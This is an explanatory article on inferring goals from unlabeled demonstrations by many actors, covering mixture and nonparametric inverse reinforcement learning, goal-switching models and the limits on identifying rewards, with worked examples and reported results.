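# Inferring goals from data produced by many actors with conflicting aims

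## What is hidden when demonstrators want different things

Imitation learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns to act from recordings of others, such as people steering robot arms, drivers, or mice in a maze. A *demonstrator* is any person or agent whose recorded behavior serves as training data, though many demonstrators never intended to teach.

Standard methods assume that all the behavior in a dataset serves one fixed purpose, but this is often untrue of real data. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) describes a driver who wants to get to the store safely one day and is rushing to a meeting on another. Both drives end up in the same log. The driver's purpose is a *latent variable*, meaning that it shaped the data but was not recorded. If each drive were labeled with its purpose, the problem would split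 into one ordinary problem per purpose, but Babeş-Vroman and colleagues point out that unlabeled recordings are much easier to come by.

### Basic terms

Most of this work uses a mathematical framework called the Markov decision process, illustrated here with motorway driving. The *state*, $s$, is the situation at one moment, here the car's lane and speed and the positions of the other cars. The *action*, $a$, is what the driver does next, such as braking or changing lanes. A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a driver's policy might give a 70% probability of overtaking when behind a slow truck. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states and actions, such as a single drive from on-ramp to exit.

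A *reward function*, $r(s,a)$, represents what the driver wants by assigning a number to each state or action. Tailgating might get a large negative number for a cautious driver and one closer to zero for a driver who is late. Many methods compute the reward as a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable quantities such as speed or the distance to the car ahead. In these methods, two drivers with different aims differ only in their weights.

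*Behavioral cloning*, one of the two main ways to learn from trajectories, predicts the demonstrator's next action without estimating the goal, so a cloned driver brakes where the recorded drivers braked. Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the quantity to minimize as the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid h, g)$, where $h$ is the history so far and $g$ is the task. Without a goal label, $g$ drops out of the formula. If the policy uses only the current state, most of $h$ drops out too.

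*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) estimates a reward function that explains the behavior, then computes a policy from it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares IRL with cloning, using the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. Cloning might teach the robot to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never reached. IRL might learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which the robot can apply anywhere. Inferring a reward function is harder, though, because many reward functions can explain the same behavior.

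*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, shows that economists independently arrived at nearly the same mathematics as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). One of its examples shows why it is useful to estimate goals at all. Denmark had taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data could not show how buyers would respond to a lower tax. A group of economists therefore estimated what car buyers wanted and used those estimates to compute what they would do under other tax rates. In the largest application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a route preference function to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

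### How a goal turns into choices

To work back from behavior to goals, a method needs an assumption about how goals produce behavior. Perfect optimization won't do. A perfect optimizer almost always has a single best action in each state, so one sloppy lane change would rule out the driver's true goal. The usual replacement is *soft-optimal choice*, in which the demonstrator picks better actions more often but not always:

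$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\sigma\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q(s,a')/\sigma\right)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards counting somewhat less than immediate ones. The number $\sigma$ is the *temperature*. The sum in the denominator runs over every available action $a'$ and makes the probabilities add up to one.

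Suppose a driver can either overtake or stay put, and overtaking is worth one unit more. The driver overtakes about 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.25, 73% at 1, and 52.5% at 10. As the temperature approaches zero, the driver always takes the best action, and as it rises without limit, all actions become equally likely.

The formula depends only on the ratio $Q/\sigma$, so doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves behavior unchanged. *PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact to omit a separate temperature. The direction of a demonstrator's weight vector represents the goal, and its length, which takes the place of the temperature, represents how greedily the demonstrator pursues that goal.

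Rawat and Rust find that the same formula rests on different explanations of why choices look random. In the economists' version, choices only look random because the demonstrator reacts to things the observer cannot see. Much of the IRL literature instead assumes a direct preference for varied behavior, and an early Bayesian version treated the randomness as error. The economists' reading is probably the most useful for data from many people, because whatever a model leaves out ends up in its noise term, including differences in what people wanted.

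### What the record may lack

Goal labels are most often missing, but other information can be missing too, and methods differ mainly in what they can work without.

*Identity labels*, which record who produced each trajectory, are sometimes available when goal labels aren't. Filos and colleagues study demonstrators whose goals and skill are unknown, but whose trajectories each carry an identifier for the agent that produced them. Their motivating case is a self-driving car surrounded by human drivers with various preferences and destinations. The method uses the identifiers to group each driver's trajectories and fit a single set of weights to them. This works only if the driver's goal stays the same throughout. It would fail for someone who goes shopping one day and races to a meeting on another, so an identity label helps narrow down the goal but can't replace a goal label.

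Babeş-Vroman and colleagues need neither label, but they must set an upper limit on the number of goals in advance, and they assume that each trajectory serves one goal throughout. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) removes the need for a preset limit by inferring the number of goals from the unlabeled demonstrations. Goals also often change partway through a recording, at moments nobody marked. For example, a driver keeps to a lane, overtakes, then parks, and a mouse in a labyrinth looks for water and later heads home. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) allows for these changes by assigning probabilities over goals to every step. Users must still choose the number of goals and supply a known or estimated model of how actions change the state.

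The data may not include the actions. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018) gives the example of YouTube tutorial videos, which show what happened but not the control signals that caused it. Its method infers the missing actions, then clones the behavior. More recent *latent action models* learn their own codes for what changes from one video frame to the next. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* that these codes can capture the background and the agent's appearance, which are unrelated to what the agent did. Any estimate of goals that relied on such codes would inherit the error.

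Demonstrators' skill may also be hidden. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) deals with unlabeled demonstrations from people of unknown expertise, and Babeş-Vroman and colleagues noted that much of the work on multiple experts assumes they all want the same thing and differ only in reliability. Skill and goals are easy to confuse. A driver who keeps missing the fastest route may be bad at finding it, or may prefer the scenery on another route. In the choice rule, a high temperature and a different reward function can produce similar behavior, at least in a short recording.

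### Three forks in a road

A small example shows what goes wrong when a learner ignores that demonstrators have different goals. Two travelers each walk a road with three forks. The branches rejoin after every fork, so both travelers pass all three. One always goes left and the other always goes right. The dataset contains one trip from each traveler but doesn't record their names or goals.

A behavioral clone whose only input is the current fork goes each way with probability 1/2, because the data contain one left turn and one right turn at each fork. The three forks give eight possible routes, each with probability 1/8. Only two of them, all left and all right, appear in the data, so the clone takes a route nobody demonstrated 3/4 of the time, even though its turn frequencies at every fork match the data exactly. On a road with ten forks, it would follow a demonstrated route about once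 in 500 trips.

IRL with a single reward function does no better. If a left turn has reward $w$ and a right turn has reward 0, the two values of $Q$ differ by $w$, because the road ahead is the same either way. The probability of going left is then $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w/\sigma})$. The pooled data contain three left turns and three right turns, so their probability is $p^3(1-p)^3$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$, where $w = 0$. The fitted traveler has no preference and chooses like someone at infinite temperature, although the two real travelers had opposite preferences, each as strong as the data could express. The fit is also poor. It gives the six recorded turns a probability of 1/64, while separate weights for the two travelers could bring that probability as close to 1 as desired.

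If the clone remembers its first turn, it still starts left or right with probability 1/2, but after a left turn the data contain only more left turns, so it keeps going left. Every route it takes is now one that a traveler walked. However, it copies one of the two travelers at random, and nothing in its training makes one a better choice than the other.

The failure depends on what the state includes. If the branches had led to separate roads, the clone's current road would have shown which first turn it took, and even the clone without memory would have stayed consistent.

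*Physical AI* describes the same problem in robotics, where some demonstrators pick up a cup by the handle and others by the rim. A policy that averages the two can fail by producing a grasp that is neither. Several training methods keep the alternatives separate. On one insertion task with a tolerance of one millimeter, the survey reports 83.3% success for one such method and 6.7% for ordinary regression. It also notes that a policy that can represent several strategies may still switch between them midway, as the forgetful clone does at the second fork.

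### Three separate questions

"Inferring the goal" from mixed data can mean at least three tasks, and a method can succeed at one while failing at another.

One unknown is which goals are present in the data. In the forks example, the goals are "left" and "right", and the single reward function missed both. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues infer the goals with expectation-maximization, which alternates between sorting trajectories into groups and fitting a reward to each group.

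Which goal produced a particular trajectory is also hidden, even when the full list of goals is known. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal after seeing the trajectory, called the *posterior*, is proportional to how common the goal is times how probable the trajectory would be under it. Suppose each traveler now takes the wrong branch one time in ten, and an unknown traveler, equally likely to be either, sets out. Before the first turn, the probability that this is the left-going traveler is 0.5, however well anyone understands the two goals. It rises to 0.9 after one left turn and to about 0.988 after a second.

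The last question is which goal the learner should adopt, and the answer may be none. One motivating application for Babeş-Vroman and colleagues is surveillance in a train station, where some people buy tickets and go to their trains while others wait to pick somebody up. A system that sorts people by what they are trying to do needs answers to the first two questions but has no reason to adopt anybody's goal.

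When their learner has to act, it is supposed to serve whoever produced the latest trajectory. If it is unsure who that was, it averages the candidate reward functions, weighting each by its posterior probability. Suppose the left-going traveler's weight on left turns is +1 and the right-going traveler's is −1. If one left turn raises the left-going traveler's posterior to 0.9, the average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the learner goes left. Before any turn, the average is zero and all routes score the same. So a learner that has identified both goals perfectly can still end up with the same zero reward function as one that never separated them.

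Filos and colleagues answer the last question differently. Their learner receives its own reward from experience and treats the demonstrators as a source of information about the environment they share. When a demonstrator's goal partly overlaps with the learner's, the demonstrations can speed up learning. If the demonstrations are useless or misleading, the learner is meant to fall back on ordinary reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with its own reward.

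## Grouping demonstrations and fitting a reward to each group

A learner needs goal labels to run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) once per goal. Mixture IRL works without labels by guessing the reward functions, grouping the trajectories under that guess, refitting a reward function to each group, and repeating. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues were the first to apply this loop to reward functions, and much of the later work fixes its weaknesses.

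### The two alternating steps

The model allows up to $K$ goals. Goal $k$ has a vector of reward weights $\theta_k$, so its reward function is $r_k(s,a) = \theta_k \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is the vector of features. Each goal also has a *prior weight* $\rho_k$, the share of all trajectories that serve it. The soft-optimal choice rule turns each $\theta_k$ into a policy $\pi_k$.

The *E-step* (for expectation) holds the rewards fixed and computes the probability $z_{ik}$ that trajectory $\xi_i$ belongs to group $k$:

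$$z_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k \prod_{(s,a)\in\xi_i} \pi_k(a \mid s)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \rho_j \prod_{(s,a)\in\xi_i} \pi_j(a \mid s)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, with the product running over every step of the trajectory. The probability of a trajectory also depends on how the environment responds to each action, but that factor is the same for every goal and cancels.

The *M-step* (for maximization) holds these memberships fixed and refits everything else to the $N$ trajectories:

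$$\rho_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{ik}, \qquad \theta_k = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{ik} \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi_i} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The formula for $\theta_k$ is ordinary maximum-likelihood IRL, except that each trajectory is weighted by its probability of belonging to group $k$. A trajectory with a 0.9 probability counts nine times as much as one with a 0.1 probability.

The two travelers at the three forks illustrate the loop. Suppose there are two groups with equal prior weights, and the initial guess is that members of group A go left 60% of the time and members of group B 40%. The all-left trip then has probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$ in group A and $0.4^3 = 0.064$ in group B, so the E-step gives it a 0.77 chance of belonging to A. The all-right trip gets a 0.23 chance. In the M-step, 77% of group A's weighted turns are left turns, so A's probability of going left rises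 from 0.6 to 0.77. The next round raises it to 0.975 and the one after that to 0.99998, by which point the small initial difference between the groups has separated the two travelers almost completely.

But the result depends heavily on the starting guess, even on a road with three forks. If both groups had started at 50%, each trip would have belonged half to A and half to B, the M-step would have returned 50% for both, and the estimates would never have changed.

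### Puddles and a highway

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the grouping on a 5 × 5 grid with puddles between the start and the goal. They used five trajectories from an expert who walked around the puddles to the goal and seven from another who ignored the puddles. They set $K$ to 5 to allow for more than two groups.

After one round, the algorithm gave a path by the puddle-avoider a high probability of belonging to that expert, and gave a path by the other expert a very low one. It gave a third path a probability of 0.3. The expert who ignored puddles had walked that path, but some doubt was reasonable because someone who ignores puddles will sometimes miss them anyway. After ten rounds, the clear paths were in the right groups and the ambiguous ones were spread over several. Only two of the five groups' policies were distinct, and the other three were copies. The extra groups did no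 harm here, although the researchers had to match groups to experts by hand.

In the harder highway test, a car moves at constant speed along three lanes with an off-road strip on either side, and the driver can only steer left, steer right or go straight. A human subject drove in four styles: "Safe" (avoiding collisions and staying on the road), "Student" (avoiding collisions but not minding leaving the road), "Demolition" (hitting every car while staying on the road) and "Nasty" (hitting every car and not minding leaving the road). The features cover speed, collisions and off-road visits. The driver seeks collisions in two styles and avoids them in the other two, so the data contain directly conflicting goals as well as variety. The algorithm ran for ten rounds with $K$ set to 6.

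The evaluation used a new trajectory from the driver Student. The learner had to infer Student's goal and then drive in a way that would score highly under Student's own reward function.

### Serving a new demonstrator

The learner plans with the posterior-weighted average of the reward functions because of the way rewards add up. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the E-step formula gives to goal $k$ after part of the new trajectory, and let $f_\pi(s,a)$ be how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting less. The policy's total reward under goal $k$ is the sum of $f_\pi(s,a)\,r_k(s,a)$ over all states and actions, and its expected total over the uncertain goals is

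$$\sum_k p_k \sum_{s,a} f_\pi(s,a)\, r_k(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} f_\pi(s,a) \Big(\sum_k p_k\, r_k(s,a)\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the policy's total reward under a single averaged reward function. Planning once with that average therefore finds the policy with the highest expected reward, however many goals there are.

The derivation takes for granted that one unit of reward means the same thing for every goal. Behavior doesn't establish that. The choice rule in these experiments has one fixed temperature for everybody, so a group of very consistent drivers gets larger fitted weights than a group of erratic ones and pulls harder on the average. (Averaging conflicting goals raises other problems, which a later section takes up.)

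Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compared this approach with two simpler ones. One used only the new trajectory, and the other pooled it with all the earlier drivers' data and fitted a single reward function. The mixture approach did much better than both.

The makeup of the data suggests why pooling failed. Two of the four driving styles seek out collisions and two avoid them, so the pooled evidence about collisions largely cancels, even though avoiding collisions is the only thing Student cares about. Two of the styles deliberately stay on the road, so a pooled fit includes some aversion to leaving it, which Student lacks. The learner that ignored earlier drivers avoided these errors but had to infer a reward function from a few seconds of driving. The mixture learner needed the same few seconds only to select among reward functions already learned from earlier data.

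The researchers also tried seven algorithms in the M-step. The two that maximize the likelihood of the demonstrations did best, as one would expect, because the M-step formula maximizes that likelihood.

### Bad starting points

Each full round of expectation-maximization (EM) never lowers the likelihood of the data, so the loop can stop at a solution that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists elsewhere. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) proposes a way to start closer to a good solution that takes little computation. The method adds up the features along each trajectory, so a taxi trip might become the number of kilometers driven on highways and the number on local streets. It then groups these totals with a standard clustering algorithm, fits a reward function to each cluster, and uses the result as the starting guess for EM.

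They tested it on randomly generated grids with three kinds of agent, each preferring to cross one type of terrain, such as water, dirt or grass. Across 100 such worlds, EM took about 17 rounds on average from random starts and between three and four with the warm start. Grouping error fell from 0.13 to 0.03, where 0 is perfect. The value lost by acting on the learned rewards fell from 6.75 to 3.70, about the same as the 3.65 lost by a version given the true labels.

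However, the average negative log-likelihood on new trajectories barely differed, at 20.05 for random starts and 19.65 for the warm start, a gap within the margin of error. So a poor set of goals can predict behavior almost as well as a good one. This weakens the usual defense against bad starts, which is to run EM many times and keep the run with the highest likelihood.

Snoswell and colleagues also prove that the warm start is near-optimal if the typical trajectories for different goals are well separated in feature space. They call a start near-optimal if the next round of EM would hardly change the memberships, so the theorem shows only that the warm start is near a fixed point of the algorithm. The evidence that this point matches the demonstrators' actual goals comes from the grid experiments.

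The warm start still cut training time from 198 minutes to about 68, with about the same likelihood, on GPS records from taxis in Porto, Portugal, where the true goals are unknown. A simpler variant, which uses each cluster's average features directly as its reward weights, saved no time. Snoswell and colleagues attribute this to the heavy overlap between clusters in the data. One fitted reward function, which favored higher speed limits, covered 85–90% of the drivers. The rest differed in the districts and road types they favored.

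### An unknown number of goals

Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, replaced the preset $K$ with a rule that lets the data open new groups. It considers one trajectory $\xi$ at a time while holding the others in place:

$$P(\text{join group } k) \propto n_k \, P(\xi \mid \theta_k), \qquad P(\text{open a new group}) \propto \alpha \, P(\xi \mid \theta_{\text{new}})$$

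Here $n_k$ is the number of other trajectories in group $k$, $\theta_{\text{new}}$ is a new set of reward weights drawn from a prior distribution, and $\alpha$ is a constant that controls how readily new groups form. The resulting model is a *Dirichlet process mixture*.

Suppose nine trajectories are split into groups of six and three, and $\alpha$ is 1. Before we look at the tenth trajectory, it has a 60% chance of joining the larger group, a 30% chance of joining the smaller, and a 10% chance of starting a new one. If it is 20 times as probable under the new group's weights as under either existing group's, the chance of a new group rises to 69%. Larger groups are more likely to gain members, but a trajectory that fits none of them can still start a new group. The same rule applies when a new demonstrator arrives later, so that person can be assigned a goal that none of the original demonstrators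 had. By contrast, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had to assume that newcomers come from the same population as the original demonstrators.

Choi and Kim compared EM with the Dirichlet process model on a simulated highway with three kinds of driver. One liked to drive fast in the left lane without collisions, another to do the same in the right lane, and the third to drive slowly and hit other cars. With $K$ set to the correct number, 3, EM lost 4.53 units of value per trajectory on average and used only 2.2 groups. With $K$ set to 6, it lost 0.89 and used 3.1 groups. Fitting each trajectory separately lost 0.52, and the Dirichlet process model lost about 0.35. EM with the correct number of goals therefore did worst, which Choi and Kim attribute to EM settling on poor solutions. The extra groups at $K = 6$ probably helped because two styles that start out merged can still split into separate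 groups.

The other test used the video game *Mario Bros.*, with three trajectories from each of four players. One player was good at everything, one collected coins and avoided killing enemies, one killed enemies and avoided coins, and one rushed to the end and ignored both. EM failed to recover the players even with 100 restarts. For example, it put two of the enemy-killer's trajectories in the same group as another player's. The Dirichlet process model misplaced one of the coin collector's trajectories and split the enemy-killer's between two groups, so it found five groups for four players. The fitted weights were easy to interpret. For example, the coin collector's group had +1.00 for coins and −0.81 for kills.

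The user still influences the number of groups, because a larger $\alpha$ produces more of them. The spread of the prior over reward weights also affects the number, because it determines how often a random draw fits a trajectory well enough to justify a new group.

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gives every demonstration its own reward function and temperature instead of forming groups. It treats the reward functions as draws from one shared distribution and estimates that distribution along with them. The other demonstrations therefore help estimate the reward function for a short one, even if none of them has the same goal. On randomly generated problems with one 50-step demonstration per task, the results improved as demonstrations were added, while a version that assumed one common reward function slowly got worse. The method doesn't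 produce a short list of goals that someone could name. It seems better suited than grouping to goals that differ by degree, such as how much risk a driver accepts, where any boundary between groups would be arbitrary.

Choi and Kim's rewards are weighted sums of features that someone has to choose in advance. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses neural networks instead. A shared base network turns the raw description of a state into reward features, and each goal has its own smaller network on top. The method adds a smaller network when a trajectory starts a new group and deletes one when its group becomes empty.

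Open-ended models require a lot of computation because any trajectory might start a new group, and each group needs its own reward function. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, reduce the computation by resampling the memberships, which removes groups with very little probability, and by taking a single step toward the best reward in each round instead of solving for it completely. They prove that the procedure converges, but only to a local optimum, so a bad starting point can still lead to a poor result.

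Continuous movement is even harder to handle. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) tried a nonparametric method on simulated robots. They estimated that, with full planning, each pass through 30,000 recorded steps would take about 50 hours. A faster version without planning put almost everything into one group on three of the five robots, and its groups had almost no relation to the true ones on any of the five.

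### Grouping by behavior before fitting rewards

In all the mixture methods above, grouping and reward fitting depend on each other. A trajectory in the wrong group distorts that group's reward function, which then causes more trajectories to be wrongly assigned to the group. CoMI-IRL, a method from Mone and colleagues, avoids this loop by finishing the grouping before fitting any reward.

A neural network converts each trajectory into a list of numbers. Training pulls together two slightly different encodings of the same trajectory, pushes apart the encodings of different trajectories, and matches short segments to the trajectory they came from. The method then links each trajectory to its nearest neighbors and looks for clumps in the resulting network of links. The number of clumps becomes the number of groups. Ordinary single-goal IRL then runs on each group separately.

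Mone and colleagues compared it with Ess-InfoGAIL, a neural imitation method that jointly learns behavior and groups through a hidden code (a later section explains this family). Ess-InfoGAIL needs a few labeled trajectories and a fixed number of groups, which they set to 3, 6 and 12. The table shows how well each method's groups match the true ones, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

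| Simulated robot | True number of modes | Ess-InfoGAIL, 3 groups | Ess-InfoGAIL, 6 groups | Ess-InfoGAIL, 12 groups | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Pusher | 6 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Ess-InfoGAIL's best score on every robot came with the correct number of groups, and even that score matched CoMI-IRL's on only one robot. The tests with a wrong number were severe, though. Those with too many groups duplicated the labeled examples, in effect labeling one behavior as two. Some datasets were also easy enough that a standard clustering algorithm, given the correct number of groups and no neural encoding, also scored 1.00, as it did on Pusher and Hopper. The encoding helped on Reacher and Walker, where the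 same algorithm scored only 0.43 and 0.53 without it.

Reacher also shows that grouping by behavior can separate demonstrations that serve the same goal. The robot is a two-jointed arm that reaches for one of six targets. CoMI-IRL found twelve groups, two for each target, because the arm can reach the same point with its elbow bent either way. The true reward depends only on how close the fingertip gets to the target, so splitting the groups this way made the learned rewards less accurate. On a measure of distance from the true reward function, where 0 is a match, the separate rewards from the better version of CoMI-IRL averaged 0.71, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with six groups. When the researchers merged each pair by taking whichever of the two rewards was higher, the distance fell to 0.54. But merging requires knowing which groups share a goal, which is part of what one wants to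 learn from real data.

People with different goals can also behave similarly. Suppose two taxi drivers follow the same route for 200 road segments, except that one of them turns off to avoid a toll. In the E-step formula, the shared segments have about the same probability under both goals and cancel out, so the single turn determines the grouping. An encoding of overall movement can register the turn too, but its training doesn't treat the turn as more important than a long wait at a traffic light. Grouping by reward therefore works better when goals differ at only a few decisive moments. Mone and colleagues' robot experiments don't test this, because the robots' goals, such as running forward, running backward and standing still, produce movements that look different throughout.

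LiMIIRL compromises by first grouping trajectories by behavior, after which EM can move any trajectory that a different reward function explains better. No method, including grouping by reward, can separate two goals if the recordings contain no moment at which those goals lead to different actions.

### Goals that change partway through

The methods so far assume that each trajectory serves one goal from beginning to end. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) relaxes this assumption by dividing the observations themselves into small groups, each of which a very simple reward function can explain. Sheng and colleagues review three later models that also account for when goals change. The first blends goals smoothly over time, which fits poorly with evidence that animals jump between distinct strategies. The second treats switching as random, with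 probabilities that depend only on the current goal, so it cannot represent a mouse that gives up because it has grown tired. The third adds memory by including recent history in the state, but the number of states grows quickly. Remembering two positions in a maze with 127 locations requires 16,129 states.

Sheng and colleagues' own model, PRISM, uses a small recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of the trajectory from step to step. At step $t$ it outputs a probability $g_{t,k}$ for each goal, and the model combines this with how well each goal explains the action:

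$$P(z_t = k) = \frac{g_{t,k}\,\pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_{j} g_{t,j}\,\pi_j(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $z_t$ is the goal in force at step $t$. The formula resembles the E-step for whole trajectories, with two differences. It uses the likelihood of one action instead of the product over a whole trajectory, and it replaces the fixed prior weight $\rho_k$ with $g_{t,k}$, which depends on what has happened so far. The M-step again fits a reward function to each goal, weighting each step by the probability that the goal was in force at that step.

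A single action is weak evidence, so the network must rely mainly on its running summary to keep the inferred goal steady. In the mouse experiment below, Sheng and colleagues also penalized rapid switching during training.

They first tested the model on a simulated agent with a hidden frustration counter. The agent heads for one corner of a grid, and each time it hits a barrier, the chance that it gives up and turns back rises by 15 percentage points, up to a maximum of 90%. The model's inferred switches followed the counter. The model recovered the reward for turning back more accurately than a method with a single reward function (an error of 5.60 against 6.74), but the single-reward method was slightly more accurate for the original goal (2.06 against 2.40).

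The main test used recordings of ten thirsty mice that explored a labyrinth in the dark for seven hours. Water was available at one end point, at most once every 90 seconds. With three goals, PRISM recovered reward functions that appear to represent seeking water, going home and exploring. Its log-likelihood on new data was −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for the best earlier model compared. This means it gave each recorded move a typical probability of about 52% instead of 48%, while a version with only one goal reached about 42%. The comparison calls for caution because the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse took at that step. If the score uses the same outputs, the predictions depend partly on the actions they are supposed to predict.

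Sheng and colleagues then applied PRISM to recordings of people operating robot arms by remote control. They compressed the camera images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. With four goals, the model divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and idling. The boundaries were consistent across objects and settings.

The researchers chose four goals because people could interpret the result, although the likelihood kept rising up to six, the most they tried. With five or more, the segments became too short to name, and the extra goals captured brief adjustments of the gripper.

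It is also debatable whether these are goals. An operator who puts a cup on a shelf wants one thing throughout, and grasping and carrying are steps toward it. Similarly, a mouse that turns from the water port toward home may have changed its goal, or it may have wanted the same things all along and become less thirsty. If the recorded state had included thirst, a single reward function might have fit both stretches of behavior. An apparent change of goal can therefore depend on what the recording left out.

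## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal about goals

More data would settle some of these doubts but not others. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value uniquely. If a goal isn't identifiable, neither more data of the same kind nor a better algorithm will determine it. Only a different kind of data or an extra assumption can help.

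### Many reward functions, one policy

Suppose an observer knows a demonstrator's policy perfectly, down to the exact probability of every action in every state. The reward function is still open. Take any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward $r$ with

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. This change, known as *potential shaping*, does not alter the policy.

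For example, a commuter can drive to work over a bridge or by another road. Without discounting, if $v$ is −5 on the bridge and 0 everywhere else, shaping adds 5 to the reward for driving onto the bridge and subtracts 5 from the reward for driving off it. The total for each trip stays the same, so a commuter who loves getting onto the bridge and hates leaving it behaves just like one who doesn't care about bridges.

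The difference is harmless while the roads stay as they are. Suppose the bridge closes, and cars that turn toward it meet a barrier and are sent back home. If the turn subtracts 1 point for time and fuel, a planner with the original reward function takes the other road. A planner with the shaped reward function gains 4 points on every attempt, so it keeps driving to the barrier.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that behavior determines a reward function only up to shaping, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to continuous states and actions, where the rewards for actions the demonstrator never takes are also undetermined.

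Outside knowledge can remove the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust mention the example of knowing a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. For example, if the observer knew that picking a road at random is worth zero on average wherever the commuter is, only one reward function would fit.

Scaling the reward and the temperature by the same factor is the other way to change the reward without changing behavior, because the choice rule depends only on their ratio. So behavior alone can't show whether one person wants something more than another does.

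### The same goal in two environments

Recordings from a second environment can rule out most of the shaped alternatives. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied experts who share one reward function but act in environments that respond differently, or who discount the future at different rates. For one expert, every choice of $v$ gives exactly one reward function that explains the policy:

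$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

This leaves one unknown number per state. A second expert gives a second equation of the same form, with a different $\pi$, $P$ or $\gamma$ and another unknown function $v$. Since $r$ is the same in both, the two right-hand sides must be equal for every state and action, which gives a set of linear equations with $2|S|$ unknowns, where $|S|$ is the number of states. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to all rewards never changes behavior. The reward function is identifiable up to that constant exactly when the equations have rank $2|S| - 1$.

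In the commuter's case, a second commuter with the same tastes who lives near the closed bridge would show whether turning toward the bridge has any appeal. Rolland and colleagues found that the condition often holds, and all 100 of their randomly generated pairs of environments met it. On a grid of 100 cells, changing how often a move went astray was enough to meet the condition, and so was changing only the discount factor.

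No number of experts is enough to identify the reward function if the state includes something that develops entirely on its own, such as the weather. Drivers may love or hate rain, but they can't change it, so their driving won't reveal which. The recovered reward function can still be useful. On a grid with wind, four experts who had experienced different winds provided enough information to plan optimally under any other distribution of winds, although the reward function remained unidentified. In a model of a firm's investments, the reward became exactly identifiable once the researchers specified which three quantities it depended on.

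All of these results require the experts to have the same goal. An expert with a different goal introduces a new reward function as well as a new $v$, so the right-hand sides no longer have to be equal. A learner with mixed data can therefore benefit from varied environments only if it is given or can infer which demonstrators share a goal.

### Different mixtures, the same data

Grouping the demonstrators has its own identifiability problem. Suppose half of a population chooses option A with probability 0.9 and the other half chooses it with probability 0.1. If each person makes one choice, A comes up 50% of the time, just as it would if everybody were indifferent. Observing more people would not distinguish the two cases if each still made only one choice.

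The difference appears when each person makes two choices. The probability that a person chooses A both times is $0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.41$, compared with 0.25 if everyone is indifferent. But other populations also give 0.41, as the table shows.

| Population | A | AA | AAA | AAAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A half the time | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Half choose A 90% of the time, half 10% | 50% | 41% | 36.5% | 32.8% |
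| 40% choose A about 99% of the time, 60% about 17% | 50% | 41% | 39.1% | 38.5% |
| 32% always choose A, 32% never do, 36% are indifferent | 50% | 41% | 36.5% | 34.3% |

Two choices can show that people differ, but not how. Three choices distinguish the two populations with two types each, although detecting the gap between 36.5% and 39.1% reliably would take more than a thousand people. The population with three types matches the original one on every sequence of three choices, so distinguishing them requires a fourth choice. An observer who doesn't know the number of types in advance therefore needs longer records than one who does.

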